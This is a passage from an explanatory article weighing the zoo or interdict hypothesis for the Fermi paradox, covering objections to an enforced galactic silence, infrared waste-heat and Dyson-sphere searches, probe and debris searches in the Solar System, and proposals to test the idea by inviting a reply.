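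Inheritance from a common origin can explain the restraint of the old civilizations but not that of the new ones. In Forgan's test, a young civilization absorbs the older culture because it receives signals from the moment it can detect them, but an interdict forbids those signals. Humanity has had radio for more than a century and has developed its own ideas about contacting others, including some enthusiasm for it, without hearing of any rule. If we live under an interdict, we have not inherited it, and neither has any other species at our stage, so somebody has to persuade the newcomers or stop them.

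### Poachers and police

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would keep so much in reserve. Citing Fogg, Hanson accepts that some groups might leave some places undeveloped as sources of information, but expects diminishing returns. Observers would learn much less from the billionth living planet than from the first few. Groups that used more of their resources would have an advantage over groups that did not. Keeping poachers out of the preserves would also take substantial resources, because space is so large.

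The argument from competition is weaker against Fogg's hypothesis than against a ban on most of the Galaxy. If only 0.6 percent of stars have living planets, a group that broke the ban throughout its own territory would gain only about 0.6 percent more stars, which seems too few to decide a contest between empires. Diminishing returns are a more serious objection, because they weaken the motive for protecting all 1.5 billion systems, and the Earth in its microbial age may have been one of the less interesting ones. Poaching is the hardest objection to answer, because a poacher needs only one unguarded system, so the guards would have to watch all of them indefinitely.

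The best reply is that the established powers have all the advantages over a newcomer. They are billions of years ahead in technology, they already occupy the surrounding stars, and they know where new civilizations can arise because they have been studying the planets that have life. A species that has just learned to build starships has only its home system and can't go anywhere else without their permission. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch consider a version of this reply in which Bracewell's "pre-emptive civilization" enforces its rules on those that come later. On this view newcomers don't need to share the same motives, so their number hardly matters, and the Galaxy could be quiet even if 10,000 young species wanted to contact us.

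This seems right for newcomers, and it answers much of the dissenter problem, but it does not explain who would restrain the old civilizations that enforce the rule. They are equals or nearly so, and each has colonies that may drift away from its original culture. Punishing one of them could mean a war between powers with the resources of many stars. Wright and colleagues note that European states kept some distant colonies in line only by sending military force at great expense, and the distances here are far greater. Forgan concludes that if a Galactic monoculture exists, it was most likely imposed by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of much of the Galaxy. Fogg, by contrast, describes a mutual agreement.

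De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, suggests that artificial intelligences that met would merge, leaving no "rogue entities" to break the silence. The paper attributes that silence mainly to efficient use of resources, not to a ban. A merged network tens of thousands of light-years across would still have to keep its distant parts in agreement, using signals that take tens of thousands of years to cross it.

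## What an enforced silence would look like

A ban on interfering with young worlds might only forbid landing, so that nobody settles or exploits the Solar System. It might also forbid signalling to us, or even require every civilization to hide anything we could see from here.

If the interdict only bans landing, we should find no settlers in the Solar System, though quiet probes might be here, since Fogg's civilizations want to study living planets. The rest of the sky would look inhabited, because neighbours could send us messages and we might see their industry around nearby stars. If the ban also covers signalling, we would receive no messages, but civilizations would still leak radio waves and give off waste heat as infrared radiation. An old, crowded Galaxy would reliably look empty only if its civilizations also had to hide. Even that rule would not bind the inhabitants of other galaxies,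 who never joined the agreement. If those galaxies look natural too, either hiding is the custom everywhere or something other than the ban explains their appearance.

The radio silence alone can be explained without anyone hiding. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (Villarroel, Watters and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 search for transmitters stronger than about 10 trillion watts. The search found that fewer than 0.1 percent of star systems within 50 parsecs (160 light-years) have one that broadcasts continuously, either in all directions or towards the Earth. The 10-trillion-watt threshold is some 20 million times the power of a strong television transmitter, so the search would have missed a neighbour that leaks radio waves as we do. Large-scale engineering would be harder to overlook than such a leak.

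### Natural-looking neighbours

Hanson expects advanced life to rebuild the places it settles. Colonists could turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, or surround the star with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures much of its light. They might even take the star apart. Any of this would change how the star looks, so Hanson thinks we would know if colonists had aggressively settled most of the nearby stars and left ours as a preserve. Yet astronomers can explain the nearby stars very well as dead matter.

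Fogg's hypothesis does not easily explain why we see no sign of settlement around nearby stars, because the ban it proposes protects only 0.6 percent of stars. About 99 of the 100 or so stars within 20 light-years would be open to settlement, and in his scenario colonists have had more than 4 billion years to build something we could see.

Making the preserve larger does not solve the problem. Hanson points out that our Galaxy looks much like its neighbours, so it is unlikely to be a preserve surrounded by galaxies that civilizations have rebuilt. That leaves what Hanson calls a "common zoo", in which civilizations have set aside nearly all visible matter in the universe. Civilizations in different galaxies would have to agree to this and punish any that broke the agreement. One star's energy might be enough to power an intermittent signal that we could detect from across the universe.

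Hanson also lists explanations that need no such agreement. Large-scale engineering may be practically impossible, the most efficient structures may look natural, or astronomers may badly misunderstand stars. If any of these is true, settled stars look like empty ones anyway, and the ban only has to cover landing and signalling. The first seems the most believable, since nobody has shown how to build a Dyson sphere, but it is a guess about technology billions of years ahead of ours.

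### Using little energy, or hiding it

A more modest reply is that mature civilizations could build large structures but have little use for them. This fits Fogg's steady state, in which growth has ended. Our instruments would also miss even enormous industries. In the fifth paper of their infrared search, published in August 2026, lead author Olivia Curtis, Wright and colleagues estimate the waste heat from all of humanity's solar panels in space at about 40 megawatts. Their method detects only energy use some 20 orders of magnitude greater. An astronomer using it in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, would confidently detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 5 to 10 parsecs (16 to 33 light-years).

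A Galaxy full of frugal civilizations could look natural to us. But nearly all of them would have to stay frugal for billions of years, which is another soft assumption. Exceptions matter less here than under a ban on landing, because we could easily overlook one extravagant colony around a faint star on the far side of the Galaxy.

Civilizations that use a lot of energy would have to hide the resulting heat. They could not store it forever, but they could release it at a lower temperature, where our surveys are less sensitive. This would take a much larger structure. By a rough calculation, a sphere that captured all the Sun's light and radiated it at 300 kelvin (27 °C) would be 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. At 30 kelvin it would be 100 times wider, more than five times the width of Neptune's orbit. The astronomer Brian Lacki searched for an extreme case, entire galaxies behind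 screens barely warmer than the background radiation of space. According to Wright and colleagues, that search covered about 3 million galaxies and found none hidden this way. Civilizations could also aim their heat away from us, which the infrared searches do not allow for.

Hiding also takes foresight. The light we now receive from a civilization 10,000 light-years away left it 10,000 years ago, when it could see the Earth only as it was 20,000 years ago. It would have had to start hiding while it still saw a planet of hunter-gatherers. Wandel's suggestion that concealment need last only a few thousand years therefore works best for close neighbours. More distant civilizations must either predict that telescopes will be invented or hide from every planet with life all the time. The light we now receive from the galaxy M77, which is in the August 2026 sample, left about 46 million years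 ago, long before humans existed.

Local keepers could avoid this problem by controlling what reaches us. Ćirković describes Stephen Baxter's "planetarium hypothesis", in which an advanced civilization creates the illusion of a natural sky. Distant civilizations would then not need to cooperate, but we could not trust any astronomical observation as evidence.

### Searches for waste heat

An early search for waste heat from other galaxies covered about 100,000 galaxies but could rule out only civilizations that used more than 50 to 80 percent of their galaxy's starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) gives a limit of 1.7 to 2.9 percent, based on about 20,000 galaxies. Wright and colleagues object that this figure relies on the Milky Way's brightness instead of each galaxy's own. The search also leaves out galaxies that are bright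 in the infrared because of dust or an active central black hole, where waste heat would be hardest to recognize.

Their own search covers just 129 galaxies but examines each one more closely. They modelled each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole using its brightness at up to 24 wavelengths. Adding a Dyson swarm did not improve the fit for any galaxy enough to justify the extra assumption. To find out what they could have missed, they made 1,419 test copies of the data, most of them with an artificial swarm signal mixed in. In elliptical galaxies, most of which are old and have little dust, they found half of the swarms that absorbed 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. In spiral galaxies like ours, swarms had to absorb about 20 percent before they found half of them.

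From these tests they conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies contain room-temperature swarms that absorb a quarter of the starlight. For swarms that absorb 5 percent, the limit is weaker, at 14.6 percent of galaxies. These limits support Hanson's claim that other galaxies look natural, at least if "natural" allows for a few percent of the starlight being absorbed. They rule out heavy energy use as a common outcome of settlement, but Fogg's civilizations could fill a spiral galaxy and use a tenth of its light without much risk of detection.

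A 2024 search called Project Hephaistos selected seven possible Dyson spheres from about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light-years). All seven are red dwarfs that seemed to give off too much infrared light, as they would if a swarm of collectors captured roughly 7 to 17 percent of their output. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy that appears about one arcsecond from the star in the sky. The telescope used in the 2024 search had blurred the two together.

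The other five may have the same explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies of a certain type are common enough to account for all seven. Zackrisson and colleagues are more cautious because far too few galaxies of this type are known, but they think fainter ones could make up the difference. Even if all seven candidates fail, many civilizations could exist that the search would have missed. The same team's earlier limits were weak except for swarms that cover most of a star, and only about 200,000 of the 5 million stars were bright enough at the longer infrared wavelengths to appear in the catalogue.

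### Searches in the Solar System

If the ban permits observation, probes may be nearby. Villarroel and colleagues looked for them in the Earth's shadow, where satellites cannot reflect direct sunlight, so a flash is less likely to be a reflection from one. Of the 11,029 brief flashes or moving points that a sky survey recorded between 2019 and 2022, 262 were in the shadow. Only one object was of significant interest, and it may be an uncatalogued asteroid. The method detects only objects that produce their own light, so it would miss a dark or defunct probe.

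Other astronomers searched the comet 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the Solar System from interstellar space, for radio signals. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) reports 7.25 hours of observations with the Allen Telescope Array in California. Software reduced nearly 74 million detections to 211 for people to inspect, and none warranted follow-up. This ruled out transmitters stronger than 10 to 110 watts, depending on the type of signal. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, lowered the limit to about a tenth of a watt on 18 December 2025, the day before the comet's closest approach to the Earth. These searches were very sensitive, but they covered only one object, and *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) had already cited strong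 evidence that it was a comet. They would also have missed a probe that obeyed a ban on signalling.

Rubbish may be a better search target than working probes. Crawford argues that any spacefaring civilization produces debris, and that starlight pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. A quarantine might fail to keep them out of the Solar System. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, propose searching for them in lunar soil, which has been collecting dust for about 4 billion years. Grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius could travel thousands of light-years, and some would arrive slowly enough to at least partly survive the impact.

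Nobody has made this search yet. Pinault and colleagues calculate that finding no artificial grains in a cubic metre of soil would mean that Sun-like stars typically shed no more than about a tenth of an Earth mass of long-lived artificial dust over the Galaxy's history. That limit is about eight times the mass of the Moon for each star, so civilizations that shed little dust would easily go undetected. But finding such grains would show that other civilizations had existed, even if they were long dead or had hidden everything else.

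### Can any observation count against it?

Ćirković reports a complaint by Sagan, Webb and others that the zoo and interdict hypotheses make no testable predictions. Civilizations billions of years ahead of us could presumably hide whatever they liked. The complaint is fair if the interdict requires civilizations to hide, but less fair to milder versions. If the ban covers only landing and signalling, we should eventually see our neighbours, unless they use little energy. A defender can explain each failed search by supposing better concealment, but each such explanation adds to what all the civilizations must agree to do.

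Deardorff's "leaky" embargo of 1986 relaxes the ban to permit occasional contact, which makes it easier to keep than a ban that a single message would break. But Ćirković notes that people invoke it to connect the ban with UFOs, which he calls "clearly problematic" because the evidence is against UFOs being extraterrestrial. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) lists official American and British inquiries into UFOs and a NASA study, none of which found definitive evidence of alien technology on Earth. Crawford adds that nothing logically connects an unexplained sighting with extraterrestrials. A leaky embargo should leave evidence, but we have none that is convincing. If the leaks are too subtle to leave any, the hypothesis is as hard to test as it is with a total ban.

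Crawford and Schulze-Makuch take a ban seriously mainly because they think the alternatives are worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Astronomy*, they ask whether the choice is "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilizations are very rare or absent. In passages quoted by Centauri Dreams, they doubt that civilizations in a crowded Galaxy could stay hidden for long. They would have to conceal many inhabited planets, the heat from their technology and the debris they had scattered over billions of years. Hiding should therefore become harder as searches improve.

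In the June 2026 paper on technosignatures (observable traces of technology), Crawford returns to this choice and leans towards "nothing", still doubting that many civilizations would keep the same rules. He also suggests that if we find with telescopes that planets with rich biospheres are common, but never detect any technology, we might suspect that somebody is hiding it. That result would also fit a Galaxy in which life rarely develops technology, so it could not settle the matter. The choice also seems too narrow, since Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues showed that settlers could miss the Earth for long periods by chance.

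### Asking for a reply

If the keepers are listening, we could invite them to respond. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) suggests doing this through ordinary radio and television stations. Anyone observing humanity would presumably monitor these broadcasts already, so the message would not reveal our existence to them. An earlier invitation, posted on a website, relied on the less likely assumption that extraterrestrials can use our internet.

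The message would acknowledge the zoo hypothesis, say that we want contact and perhaps need help to survive, and propose a way to answer, such as on the same frequencies. de Magalhães recommends repeating it from many powerful stations and keeping records for hundreds or thousands of years. Estimates of how far away our broadcasts can be detected range from about 25 to 100 light-years, so a reply from a star at those distances would arrive 50 to 200 years after we sent the message.

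Silence would not settle the question the way an answer would. de Magalhães accepts that nobody may be listening, or that listeners may miss the message or choose to ignore it. They might be waiting for us to reach some other milestone. Fogg's civilizations would have a further reason to ignore it, since a reply would disturb what they want to study. Silence would be evidence against civilizations that are only waiting for an invitation, but we could not tell from it whether the Galaxy is empty or under a strict ban.
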